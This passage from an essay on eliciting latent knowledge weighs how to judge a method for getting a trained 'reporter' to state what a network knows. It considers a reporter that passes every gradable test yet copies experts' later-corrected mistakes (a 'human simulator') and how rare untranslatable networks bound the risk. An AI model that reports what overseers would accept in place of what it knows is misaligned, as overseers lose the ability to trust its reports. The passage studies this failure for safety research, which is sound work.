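The most worrying result would be a reporter that passed every test people could grade at the time, then repeated experts' mistakes on questions the experts resolved only later. If this happened in many training runs without anyone trying to cause it, the human simulator would be a typical outcome, and the method would fail even the typical-case standard. It would be worse if several different methods failed on the same questions, because developers could not use one method to check another.

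A single strange network should have less influence. Suppose 300 training runs produce one network that nobody can translate. That network refutes the claim that the method works on everything in $M$. But it raises the bound on the share of bad networks only from about 1% to 1.6%, which could still be acceptable when mistakes are reversible. Researchers should be more concerned if such networks become more common as models improve.

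Failure to find a worst-case method is not evidence that trained networks have human concepts, though it is sometimes treated as a reason to relax the demand. It does mean that developers who keep the demand may have to wait longer or give up some uses of AI. Even a proof that no method could work for every plausible world model would not show how often training produces the models on which a given method fails. Developers would then know that no future theory could remove the risk entirely, and would have to decide which powers to give an AI without such a guarantee.
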